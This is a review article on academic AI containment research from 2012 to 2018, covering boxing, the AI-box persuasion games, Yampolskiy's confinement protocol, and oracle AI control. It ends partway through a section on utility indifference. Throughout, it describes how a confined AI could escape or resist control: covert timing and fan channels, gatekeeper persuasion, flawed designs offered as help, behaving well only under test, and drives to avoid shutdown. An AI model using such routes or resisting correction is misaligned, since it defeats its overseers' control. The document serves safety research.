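# The academic AI containment literature of 2012 to 2018

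## What AI containment is, and what had been proposed before 2012

AI containment means restricting, from outside, what an artificial intelligence can affect, learn or communicate. The restrictions may be physical (a computer with no network connection), digital (software that filters what goes in and out) or procedural (rules for the staff who run the machine), and together they make up the container. Researchers also call this "confinement" or "boxing". Containment doesn't change the AI's motives, but in principle a perfect container would prevent harm whatever the AI wanted. This is much of the idea's appeal, because isolating a computer looks like ordinary engineering, unlike giving a machine reliably good intentions.

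Between 2012 and 2018, a small group of researchers examined AI containment in academic papers, with future systems in mind. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do most cognitive tasks at about human level or above. The definition used by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, stresses breadth. Under it, an AGI would reach its goals in arbitrary environments, much as the chess computer Deep Blue could win from arbitrary board positions. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The philosopher David Chalmers calls a human-level system AI, a greater-than-human system AI+ and a far-greater-than-human system AI++. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers puts an AI++ as far above the smartest people as people are above a mouse. The levels matter because a container that holds an AI may be useless against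 an AI++.

An oracle AI is built to act on the world only by answering questions. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, lists the oracle as a form of boxing and warns that even showing an AI's text to people carries some risk. The gatekeeper is the person who reads that text and could release the AI.

### Why an AI might resist its container

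The case for containing an AGI depends on the claim that it would tend to resist human control even if nobody had built it to do so. This claim entered the containment literature largely through the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that a system with harmless goals can still behave harmfully, because almost any goal gives a capable system the same few intermediate aims.

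The usual illustration is a machine that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It predicts fewer paperclips if somebody switches it off than if it keeps running, so it acts to avoid being switched off, although its designers never mentioned survival. The same kind of comparison gives it a reason to keep its present goal, since a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips, and to gather energy, materials and computing power. This reasoning applies to nearly any quantity that the machine could increase by staying in operation.

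Yampolskiy's survey of proposals for controlling such machines, *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), lists the drives Omohundro described. Intelligent machines will want to improve themselves, to be rational, to preserve their utility functions (the numerical scores by which they rank outcomes), to prevent counterfeit utility, to acquire resources and use them efficiently, and to protect themselves. A container interferes with several of these drives because it limits resources and keeps the machine within reach of people who can switch it off or rewrite its goals. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) applied this to testing in *The AGI Containment Problem*. They argued that some natural goal systems would give an AGI incentives to tamper with its test environment, to copy itself onto the internet, or to talk its operators into doing something dangerous.

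Omohundro called the drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which allows for exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a few. An AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible has no reason to gather them, and the weaker of two AIs with identical goals might destroy itself to clear the way for the stronger. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, objected more bluntly in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), which takes the thesis to be about the kind of goal-seeking systems that already exist, for which any means to winning at chess would be justified. Omohundro's abstract refers to "sufficiently advanced AI systems", but in a talk on the same paper Omohundro extended the argument to every system under discussion at that year's AGI conference, on the assumption that each would become powerful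 and keep improving itself. The containment papers need only a much weaker claim. If only some plausible AGIs would resist, and nobody can tell in advance which, a careful developer already has a reason to test all of them behind a barrier.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The technical side of containment is much older than the worry about AGI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, a three-page article in *Communications of the ACM*, described a situation that had become common on shared computers, in which a customer runs a program, the service, that belongs to somebody else and gives it confidential data to work on. Access controls can stop the service from reading anything more than the customer hands over, but they do not stop it from passing that data to the service's owner. Lampson, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, pointed out that a leak will generally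 leave the customer no sign that anything went wrong, whereas wrong answers leave evidence.

In one of Lampson's examples, a service leaks a customer's data through its bill. The service's owner must receive a copy of the bill to be paid, and the service can hide the data in the figures. A strict format limits the leak to a few bits, or a few tens of bits, per bill, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures.

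Lampson sorted the routes of escape into three classes. Storage channels are places maintained by the operating system where the service can write and an outside program can read, such as a temporary file. Even the lock that prevents two programs from using one file at the same time can be used to send a signal. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry some information and can be made to carry more. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. The service can vary how heavily it computes, which changes the load on the machine, and another program can detect the pattern by timing its own work. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but some encoding will get the message through unless the effect on the system is exactly zero.

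A program is guaranteed to be confined if it makes no calls on any other program, a rule Lampson called total isolation. The rule is impractical, since even reading a file requires a call to the operating system. Under Lampson's alternative, a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or are themselves confined. The customer, not the service, determines what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, so the customer calculates the bill from published prices and the service may only accept or refuse the job. The operating system enforces the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. Where this is too inefficient, the customer can settle for a limit on how many bits escape.

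Lampson thought a trustworthy system was possible, but doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The six examples in the note were all the leaks Lampson could think of. This limitation matters more when the confined program is a superintelligence, which might think of others. The setting also differs from that of AI containment. Lampson's service leaks data to its owner, who is waiting outside for it, and the customer inside is on guard. A contained AI does not need an accomplice, and the people it might harm are the ones who read its answers.

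### From the sealed laboratory to the leakproof singularity

Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, applied the idea to advanced machines in the book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler suggested confining machines of more than human ability so that people could examine their output and use it safely. The book also described a physical counterpart, the "sealed assembler lab", a miniature workspace for experiments with molecular machinery. According to the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a wall one centimetre thick would be to a device a thousandth of a millimetre across like a wall kilometres thick to a person, and a spark can incinerate the contents in an instant. A researcher could build almost anything in such a lab. Thick walls can hold matter in, but they are less help with a machine that is useful only because it sends information out.

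The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge pressed that point at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. His subject was the singularity, the moment when technology produces minds greater than human ones. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" and credits Vinge's essay with popularizing the term. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and described a person locked in a house with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, a master who takes one minute to consider a reply gives the prisoner nearly two years to plan the next message.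 Vinge expected a mind that was better in kind, and not just faster, to be very different from this prisoner.

Vinge's argument is an analogy, and it assumes that the masters act on the prisoner's advice. If they never did, thinking faster would not be enough to free the prisoner, but they would also have no use for it. Later proposals looked for a middle ground between acting freely on an AI's advice and ignoring it. One was to restrict what the AI could communicate. In 2008 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an oracle AI that could only answer questions. Yampolskiy's survey describes oracles ranging from a machine that will answer anything to a specialist that replies "yes", "no" or "unknown" on a single topic. It also reports the hope that an oracle might help people design a safe AI without such restrictions.

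Chalmers instead proposed cutting the AI off from the human world almost completely. He first presented the idea in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to a blog report of the talk, *The leakproof singularity* (2009), he thought simulated evolution was the most likely route to machine intelligence ("where my money is") and also the safest, because it could happen inside a virtual world that people create and monitor. In the full version, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, he argued that developers should create AI and AI+ in a simulated environment whose laws let nothing leak out. The systems could act freely inside it, perhaps even designing their own successors, while people watched to see whether they were benign.

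Chalmers then argued that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI that interests us must affect us, and merely observing it lets information out. People will also keep some means of giving the AI more access, since many of the benefits depend on it, and an AI++ that understands human psychology could work out how to make them use it. Even if conversation were forbidden, an AI++ with access to human texts could learn enough from them to influence anyone watching. Information must therefore not leak in either, but people design the simulated world, and its quirks will hold clues about them. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape from a virtual world almost certainly would.

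Even so, Chalmers recommended the method. It offers some hope with early systems, at the levels of AI and AI+, and is almost certainly safer than building the first ones with bodies in our own world. If the systems turn out well, their makers can relax the barriers in stages, allowing limited communication first and physical connection later. Otherwise, they can leave the systems isolated and slow the simulation down. Switching it off might be out of the question, as Chalmers thought that destroying conscious systems would amount to genocide. The simulation also limits the AI's speed, since the AI can run no faster than the computer that hosts its world. Chalmers saw confinement as a period of inspection, and was not convinced when Yampolskiy later advised that a confined AI should never go free. Chalmers's reasoning was that somebody will probably produce an unconfined AI+ eventually, and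 it would be better if the first one were benign.

### The AI-box experiment

Vinge and Chalmers both supposed that a clever enough machine could persuade people to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI), had already tried to act this out in 2002. People on an internet mailing list kept proposing to seal an AI in a box until it convinced them that it was safe, and insisted that nothing it said could make them release it too early. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI while the other person played the gatekeeper. The two would talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper did not release the AI.

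The first game took place in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, for $10, and the second in July against David McFadzean, for $20. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. The second game took about four hours because the gatekeeper was willing to keep listening. Yudkowsky afterwards published a protocol. The release must be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. The AI player may not offer money or anything else from the real world. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may even drop out of character. Other rules help the AI player. A single gatekeeper has sole authority over the release and may not consult anyone, and if the gatekeeper claims to run a test on the AI, the AI player decides the result.

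Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome, and the logs of Yudkowsky's games have never been published. In a July 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would only say that it would not have convinced them, and that not knowing what had happened would make it harder for them to reason themselves into feeling safe. The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. Hal Finney, another member of the list, questioned at the time how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. Finney suggested that third parties question gatekeepers in public before a game. Yudkowsky liked the suggestion and promised to propose it for the next one.

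Three more games followed, for much higher stakes. *Shut up and do the impossible!* recalls that people offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars, though they seemed more curious than convinced that they could not be persuaded. Yudkowsky won the first of these games, lost the other two, and stopped. In total, gatekeepers released the AI in three of five games. They did so in both games where they stood to forgo $10 or $20, and in one of the three where much more money was at stake. Five games are far too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what one would expect if Finney's doubt was justified.

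Others repeated the exercise. The Alignment Forum's page records 26 trials by Justin Corwin, who approached subjects instead of waiting for volunteers, set no time limit, and won many of the games but not all. One pair of players published their log, which was unusual. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, judged the original rules deficient in several ways, and wrote a revised set.

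Opinions differ on the value of these experiments, and Yampolskiy gave two assessments in the same year. In the survey of control proposals, he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than any other researcher to discredit the AI box, by demonstrating that even human-level intelligence is enough to escape from one. But in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) complained that the experiments were unscientific and that their protocol was designed to show that confinement is impossible. Yudkowsky (2002) had stated his purpose openly in a message to the mailing list headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. He wrote that people claim they cannot imagine being persuaded, and that the point of the experiment "is to show that they are wrong". The protocol page calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

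The reply succeeds for the claim that Yudkowsky set out to refute, which is that no words could ever change a resolute gatekeeper's mind. One resolute gatekeeper who yields is a counterexample, even if the other player was trying to produce one. The games are much weaker evidence that confinement is impossible. They make release too easy because the gatekeeper gives up only ten dollars, not the safety of the world. They also make it too hard because a human player is a poor stand-in for a superintelligence. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. The rules also fix the design of the container, with one guard, unlimited conversation and no colleagues. Yudkowsky suggests games against a committee on his page but reports none, and the games have no bearing on a container that permits no free conversation.

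By 2012, then, the idea had more critics than defenders. Yampolskiy's survey gives the general consensus among researchers as being that nobody could keep up such confinement successfully, and the academic work on how to do it began in that same year. The main papers are these:

- 2012: Yampolskiy, *Leakproofing the Singularity*, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, volume 19, as part of a symposium on Chalmers's article.
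- 2012: Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, *Thinking Inside the Box*, on oracle AI, in *Minds and Machines*, volume 22.
- 2016: Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, *The AGI Containment Problem*, at the Ninth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence in New York.
- 2017: Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, first as a preprint and in 2019 as a chapter of the book *Next Generation Ethics*.
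- 2021: Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, volume 70, a later paper on whether containment is possible even in theory.

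## Confinement as a computer security problem

Until 2012, people argued about boxing an AI mostly through analogies and role play. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, then treated it as a computer security problem. Security researchers routinely assume a program is hostile and work out what it could still do. There was a precedent for starting early, since researchers had studied covert channels, the unintended leaks that Lampson described in 1973, decades before attackers used them in practice (MIRI, 2014).

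### The definition and two hard cases

In *Leakproofing the Singularity*, Yampolskiy defined the AI Confinement Problem as the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment where it can exchange information with the outside only with authorisation from a "confinement authority". The restriction covers both legitimate and covert channels, and an AI that gets around it counts as having escaped.

Under this definition, a single unauthorised message breaks confinement, even if the program never leaves its machine. This is stricter than the everyday idea of escape, in which an AI copies itself onto the internet. The word "exchange" also covers information going in, so a confined AI breaks confinement if it learns something about its keepers without permission. Lampson worried only about data getting out, whereas Chalmers warned that a leakproof world must be sealed in both directions. The definition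 includes nothing about the AI's motives and doesn't specify whether the authority is a person, a committee or a set of rules.

It also does not mention harm. Suppose the authority permits the AI to answer a question about a new drug, and the drug later injures thousands of people. Nothing has escaped, because the answer was authorised. One could reply that the authority approved the recipe but not the injuries, but then somebody has to decide what an authorisation covers. If it covers everything in the text, then a message hidden in an approved answer is authorised too, and the ban on misusing legitimate channels has no effect. If it covers only what the authority understood, hidden messages rightly count as escapes, but so does every answer whose consequences people cannot follow, and those are the answers that would make a superintelligence worth building.

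Another difficulty arises when an operator gives in to persuasion. If the operator is the confinement authority and decides to connect the AI to a network, whatever follows is authorised, and the AI has not escaped. On this reading, nobody ever escaped in Yudkowsky's AI-box games, because the gatekeeper had sole authority and had to release the AI voluntarily. Yampolskiy can't have meant this, since his survey of control proposals describes those games as escapes.

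If a committee writes the rules in advance and a gatekeeper only applies them, a gatekeeper who bends them has clearly broken confinement. But the AI can then try to influence the committee, unless the committee never sees anything the AI produces. In that case, the committee has little evidence for revising the rules. Yampolskiy's advice never to release a confined AI, even one that seems benign, makes most sense as a way to remove the largest decision the AI could try to influence. Many smaller decisions remain, such as whether to act on an answer.

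### When the untrusted program is intelligent

Chalmers found it especially interesting that the worry about escaping AIs went back to Lampson's confinement problem. The two problems are only partly alike, however, because Lampson's untrusted program was limited to the channels its programmer had thought of, while an intelligent program can keep looking for new ones after it is confined.

Testing is also less reliable for an AI than for an ordinary program. If an ordinary program leaks information under certain conditions, a test that recreates those conditions will usually reveal the leak. An AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, so passing is weaker evidence that it won't leak later.

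An AI might examine the software and hardware that confine it and use what it learns to subvert them later. *Guillotine* (2025) addresses this risk with a design for a hypervisor, the layer of software that runs other programs in isolation from each other and from the machine. The design is meant for AI models that could threaten human existence, by accident or malice. *Guillotine* borrows familiar isolation techniques but treats them as insufficient, and calls for engineers to design the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage devices it depends on. Lampson had assumed that the operating system could be trusted, but that assumption needs its own justification when the confined program is intelligent.

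Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, collected reported failures of AI systems and compared AI safety with cybersecurity. They found the stakes for narrow AI to be moderate, about the same as in cybersecurity, where a bank can lose money to fraud every day and stay in business. But a superintelligence might need to succeed only once, with no chance of recovery afterwards, so the target becomes zero successful attacks. They conceded that no security system achieves this, and treating confinement as a security problem means accepting the same limit.

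### How confinement compared with the alternatives

Yampolskiy's survey shows why he pursued an approach that most of his colleagues had dismissed. It sorts the proposed responses to superintelligence into five groups: preventing its development, restricting its deployment, incorporating it into society, having it monitor itself, and various indirect solutions. The second group includes AI boxes, Chalmers's leakproof world and Bostrom's oracle.

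Yampolskiy found serious faults in most of the competing proposals. A ban on AI research or on faster processors would have to be global, but there was no global government to enforce it, and one rogue scientist could break it. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that law-abiding machines could coexist with people, but Yampolskiy expected even a slightly intelligent machine to find the loopholes in human law. Stuart Armstrong had suggested a chain of AIs, each monitoring a somewhat more capable one, with people at the bottom. Yampolskiy objected that this made a very hard problem harder by involving many systems, any of which might misjudge the more capable one it monitored. Giving machines a lasting, built-in desire to be friendly seemed very likely to work, but nobody knew how to do it.

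Confinement looked reasonable compared with these alternatives. Yampolskiy accepted that it would be extremely difficult, but pointed out that nobody had proved mathematically that it was impossible. He compared it to imprisoning dangerous people, which makes society safer even though some prisoners have escaped from maximum-security prisons. Another reason he gave was that mainstream scientists would probably accept the subject, because related work on network security, encryption and computer viruses was well funded and "highly publishable".

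The prison comparison is too favorable to AI confinement. Guards and prisoners are about equally clever, the police can recapture a fugitive, and a society can survive repeated escapes. None of this is guaranteed with a superintelligence, and Yampolskiy's later insistence on zero failures effectively abandons the comparison. It holds better for early systems of modest ability, which is consistent with the survey's claim that confinement would help "especially in the early stages".

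The symposium on Chalmers's article produced another objection. In *Introduction*, the guest editor's overview, Awret (2012) reports that the AI researcher Francis Heylighen thought confining an AI to a virtual environment would make it much less capable, because a mind depends on its surroundings. Chalmers replied to critics of this sort that developers could simulate the surroundings too, including the culture. They could, but a simulated world holds clues about its makers, as Chalmers had warned. A richer simulation would hold more, so developers may have to choose between making the AI capable and keeping it ignorant of them.

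### The protocol

Part of Yampolskiy's protocol limits what the AI may say to people, and the rest deals with the machine it runs on. *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence*, a March 2012 post on the American news blog Hot Air, described these measures for a general audience. The AI would run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, which limits its access to the real hardware and software. The computer would have no internet connection. If all else failed, researchers could slow the processor or regularly reset the system.

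Cutting the internet connection removes the AI's widest escape route. Slowing the processor addresses Vinge's point about speed, but does nothing about a mind that is better in kind. A reset interrupts plans that depend on memory. The survey mentions an older version of that idea, a proposal to require by law that an AI's memory be wiped after every job, and cites a story by the science fiction writer Gregory Benford.

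A virtual machine can deny a program direct control of the cooling fans, but a program that computes harder still heats the processor, and the fans respond. Hot Air therefore overstates the protection when it says the virtual machine would stop an AI from manipulating the fans to send Morse code to human sympathisers. The fans are one of Lampson's covert channels. A virtual machine narrows these channels, but closing them requires something stronger.

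Yampolskiy proposed two further measures to keep the AI from understanding itself. An AI that knows exactly how it works and what it runs on is better placed to find a flaw in either. The first measure is to obfuscate its source code and hardware configuration, making them hard to interpret. The second is to supply the program's important modules only in homomorphically encrypted form, so that the AI can use them for computation, and even for improving itself, but cannot analyse them.

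Obfuscation is the weaker of these measures. Programmers have long scrambled code to make it tedious to read, but determined people have often unscrambled it, as they did with the copy protection on DVDs. Cryptographers want obfuscation that nobody can undo with any reasonable amount of computing. In 2001 a group of them proved that no method can hide everything about every program while leaving it usable. Weaker forms of hiding remain possible, but a measure that only makes code tedious to analyze is a poor defense against an opponent whose main advantage is its analytical ability.

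### Homomorphic encryption as a box

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. In a toy version, the secret key is 7, and encrypting a number means multiplying it by the key, so 2 becomes 14 and 3 becomes 21. Somebody who doesn't know the key can add 14 and 21 to get 35 without learning the original numbers. The key holder then divides 35 by 7 to get the answer, 5. Anyone could break this toy cipher, but real schemes are far stronger. Since the cryptographer Craig Gentry's construction of 2009, they have supported both addition and multiplication on encrypted data, which is enough to build any computation.

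A reader on the forum LessWrong asked why, if the encryption works, only the important modules should be encrypted. The reader thought that, with a proven scheme in place, the protocol's other measures would add only a little security. The case for encrypting the whole AI is strong. The computer doing the arithmetic has no access to the underlying values, so it cannot do more work for one value than for another. Nobody can therefore infer what the AI is thinking from the machine's load, which closes the covert channel that a virtual machine leaves open. Anything the AI tries to write to a disk or a network comes out as meaningless ciphertext.

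Encrypting only some modules loses much of this protection. The unencrypted part of the AI can still signal through the load on the machine. Unlike a wholly encrypted AI, it can also see the ciphertext of its encrypted modules and try to break the cipher, so the scheme has to withstand a superintelligent codebreaker. The results of an encrypted module are also encrypted, so the rest of the AI can't read them unless somebody decrypts them each time or gives it the key.

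The best argument for encrypting only part of an AI is that computing on encrypted data is much slower than ordinary computing, so a developer might be able to encrypt a few modules but not the whole system. Slides that MIRI published from a 2016 talk on containment list homomorphic encryption under "Some Expensive Strategies", together with Yampolskiy's tightest limit on answers. Others have still tried to encrypt an entire AI. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a post on LessWrong, describes one such project. Its writer noticed in 2023 that handling a request from a malevolent user resembles boxing a superintelligence, and took up earlier work by a programmer named Trask on running an AI in encrypted form.

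Even a fully encrypted AI can affect the world through its answers, because they are useless until the key holder decrypts and reads them. A decrypted answer could still describe a harmful drug or persuade the operator. Encryption can ensure that the AI has no other channel, but the security of this one depends on the people who read the answers.

### From delay to uncontrollability

Yampolskiy made modest claims for the protocol, despite its technical detail. The 2012 abstract describes it as "aimed at making a more secure confinement environment" that "might delay" the harm from a singularity while people benefit from the superintelligence. He did not prove that the protocol would contain a superintelligence, and he hoped that security researchers would develop the work further.

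Later titles and descriptions of this work were bolder than its contents. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, reworked the material as a chapter titled "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem (and Solution)". The University of Louisville's library entry for the book promises solutions for "safe and secure confinement of superintelligent systems". But in the chapter's abstract, Yampolskiy calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes only that the protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent answer. This caution was already in the 2012 survey, which used the same phrase and warned against putting "all our eggs in one basket".

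Yampolskiy's joint work had the same modest aim. In their 2017 chapter *Security solutions for intelligent and complex systems*, Armstrong and Yampolskiy restated the problem for oracles and again said that their protocol might delay harm. They called oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs but warned that people could still fall for traps and social engineering, or come to depend on the machine. *The AGI Containment Problem*, which Yampolskiy wrote with Babcock and Kramár, judged earlier measures, including his own, "too burdensome" for competing projects. In their follow-up guidelines, Babcock and colleagues aimed to help researchers develop containment software for "intelligent programs of all levels", so that they could study the programs inside with "a certain level of safety".

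From 2019 his theoretical papers grew more pessimistic. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argued that people cannot consistently predict what a smarter system will do, even if they know its final goals. If they could predict its every decision, they could make those decisions themselves, and it would not be smarter than they are. This matters for confinement because an authority that approves an answer must form some view of its consequences. But the argument rules out only perfect prediction. A weak chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but can safely predict that the grandmaster will follow the rules and probably win, and a container's builders may need only similarly general predictions.

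Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that nobody had formally established whether people could control an AGI or a superintelligence, and gathered arguments from several fields that they could not. The published version (Yampolskiy, 2022) concluded that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". One of the arguments concerns an AI that carries out every order literally. If its owner orders it to disobey, it fails to follow orders whatever it does. Perfect obedience is therefore incoherent, but this has little bearing on whether an AI can be confined. A sealed machine that nobody consults is contained, although nobody controls it in the sense of getting it to do what they want.

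The paper's remarks on partial control matter more for boxing. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that some kinds of control may be possible in certain situations, but states that partial control is likely "insufficient in most cases". A container that provides a little more time is a form of partial control. Yampolskiy had never expected it to do more, so the later papers do not contradict the protocol. They do lower its value, because the extra time helps only if there is a permanent solution to find, and by 2022 he had come to doubt that there was one.

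## Oracle AI and the methods proposed to control it

Encryption and isolation might close every route out of a machine except the answers that people read. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), three researchers at the University of Oxford, focused on those answers in *Thinking inside the box*. They asked whether an AI that would be unsafe if free could be safe as an oracle, which only answers questions. An oracle looks harmless next to a "genie", which carries out its owner's wishes, or a "sovereign", which acts on its own goals. The researchers concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

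Stuart Armstrong, the first author, also wrote a shorter treatment alone, *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013). It appeared in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2013), the proceedings of the PT-AI conference held in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Although the volume is dated 2013, it came out in September 2012, so the chapter is a companion to the joint paper, not a later revision of it, and refers readers there for a fuller analysis.

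### The machine and its task

The Oxford researchers assumed a machine that occupies a limited space, much like an ordinary computer, and has no physical manipulators. It can consult stored copies of human writing but cannot change anything outside that space. People type questions and it replies in text. The researchers did not assume any particular way of building the AI, because nobody could predict which approach would succeed, so some of their control methods may be impossible to apply to a given design.

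Researchers who studied oracle AI assumed that the oracle might be far more intelligent than its users. In his chapter, Armstrong explained that even software with human-level skills would have an advantage. If it thought a thousand times faster than a person, it could research every reply thoroughly without a noticeable delay. Developers could train it in a skill once and copy the result, or save it at its most motivated and reload that version whenever its motivation dropped. Copies with different skills could also work together, and Armstrong suggested picturing the oracle as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people.

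Such a committee could do a lot with text alone. It could offer an altruistic gatekeeper an end to hunger and disease, and a selfish one personal rewards. It could supply a brilliant design with a hidden flaw. Or it could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare turn it off, whatever it did. This last danger doesn't require deception, and a stronger box wouldn't reduce it.

Designers need the oracle to stay in its box and to answer accurately, and even accuracy is hard to specify. Suppose a finance minister asks what a new tax would do. A complete answer would describe the effects on every household and firm for decades, which is too much to read, so the oracle must leave out almost everything and simplify the rest. Strictly speaking, some of its answer will then be false. The quality of the answer depends on whether it keeps what the minister would consider important. An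 oracle that doesn't understand this could predict the revenue correctly but omit that the tax would cause a famine, and one with bad intentions could mislead the minister using only true statements.

Designers could reward the oracle for answers that people rate as accurate, but people can only rate how accurate an answer seems. Numerical forecasts avoid this problem because anyone can compare them with the outcome. However, a forecast that people read can change the outcome. If a trusted oracle predicts that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it predicts that the bank will survive, the bank may well survive, so either forecast would be accurate. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a later forum post, warns that an oracle that takes such effects into account has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and that the most predictable worlds may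 be ones in which all humans are dead.

### Walls, resets and virtual worlds

Capability control limits what the oracle can do, whatever its goals. The simplest form is physical confinement. Armstrong described a machine in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) containing inert gas or a vacuum. Developers could surround the cage with explosives, put a willing gatekeeper in charge of the trigger, and bury everything in a concrete bunker. He trusted crude barriers more than clever ones because an oracle could conceivably hack an advanced lock with a blinking light, but could not break down a wall without limbs.

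An AI with access to a factory would have countless physical ways to escape. A well-designed box removes them, leaving social engineering as the way out. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that developers should always use physical methods, but that these methods are not enough to make an oracle safe. Armstrong expected only minor gains from further research on capability control, because "we probably already have a good idea of how to do it".

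Other methods of capability control restrict information. Developers can limit how much the oracle says, or reset it to the same starting state after every run. Armstrong credited resets with preventing certain kinds of long-term plan, but a reset erases only the oracle's memory. The people who spoke to it still remember the conversation, and the oracle can use its old answers as notes if they end up in the library it reads. Even without notes, it might infer what an identical oracle would have said yesterday and continue the same plan. It would do so only if its goals concerned what happens after the run ends, so resets work best on an oracle whose goals don't extend beyond the current question.

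A third option is to run the oracle in a virtual world. Chalmers had proposed raising an AI inside a simulation, and the Oxford researchers considered simulation as one of several layers of protection. Developers could run the oracle on a virtual machine inside another virtual machine, which Armstrong called adding "fake levels of reality". An oracle that broke out of the inner machine would still be inside the outer one, and the developers would know that it had tried to escape. If it couldn't tell which level was real, it would also have a reason to behave well at all of them.

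Armstrong ranked simulation below resets and thought it would be useful for a highly technical oracle answering equally technical questions. An oracle that designs alloys needs information about physics and chemistry but not much about its users. An oracle that gives advice on an election needs true information about the real world, which it can use to distinguish the real world from a fake one. Simulation also does nothing to prevent persuasion, because an oracle that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can still write something that changes a real reader's mind.

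Restricting what the oracle learns came last in Armstrong's ranking. He explained this with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a set of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can calculate this length, but a superintelligence would estimate it better than people can. The keepers therefore cannot know how much each question reveals, or whether it reveals too much.

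### Rules, training and utility functions

Motivational control shapes the oracle's goals. Armstrong considered it the main area for improvement, since a complete solution would completely solve the oracle problem. He noted that training an AI to behave safely is much easier than writing down a utility function with the same effect. But if developers can write one, they can verify that the AI follows it far more easily than they can interpret the results of training.

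The most natural approach is to program rules, such as "stay in the box". Armstrong's chapter goes through the terms a programmer would have to define. The definition of the oracle should cover its own code, exact copies, slightly modified copies, and separate programs that together behave as the oracle would. The box is easier to define, but "staying in" is harder because the rule must permit waste heat to leave the machine while forbidding the oracle to build a laser and blast its way out. The rule must also remain valid after a scientific revolution. If its definitions refer to electrons and the oracle discovers that electrons do not exist, the oracle could conclude that none of its restrictions apply.

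Rules that depend on time have a similar problem. Armstrong gave the example of an oracle with the moral premise that it is no crime to kill someone painlessly for a good purpose if the person would die within a microsecond anyway. If the oracle could redefine a human lifetime as a microsecond, it could use that premise to justify killing nearly anyone. The example is deliberately trivial, but people have never had to spell out how many of their rules depend on time, because they have never had to write rules for a being that can redefine its own clock. Armstrong thought that rules with clear terms could be the most secure method of all, and that the whole difficulty was defining the terms. He hoped that a few good ideas might be enough to define space and time rigorously.

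Training by human feedback avoids the need for most of these definitions. An oracle could learn about time from the ticking of a clock, and about its boundaries from experience, and it might then follow the intent of a restriction instead of its exact wording. But nobody knows what it has learned, and a concept that matched its trainers' intentions during training may not match them once it takes on a new role. Because its rewards come from people, the oracle also builds a detailed model of them and learns which responses make them more likely to reward it, which gives it practice in social engineering. Armstrong still wanted researchers to understand these methods well, because he thought it very possible that developers would train an advanced AI mainly by human feedback.

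A utility function could in principle do everything that rules and training attempt. "Friendly AI" research aimed to find one that would provably stop an AI from harming humanity. According to Armstrong, most of that research had so far shown how hard the task was, and it was not much easier for an oracle. Anyone who could design a friendly oracle could most likely design a friendly AI, and would then not need the box. He thought it more realistic to borrow parts of the theory as extra precautions, such as making the oracle discount future rewards steeply so that it has little reason to plan far ahead.

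### Calculated indifference

One of these precautions, utility indifference, came from a 2010 technical report by Armstrong. An ordinary goal-seeking machine would try to disarm the explosives around its box, because it could achieve nothing after an explosion. Utility indifference removes that incentive by setting the machine's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off.

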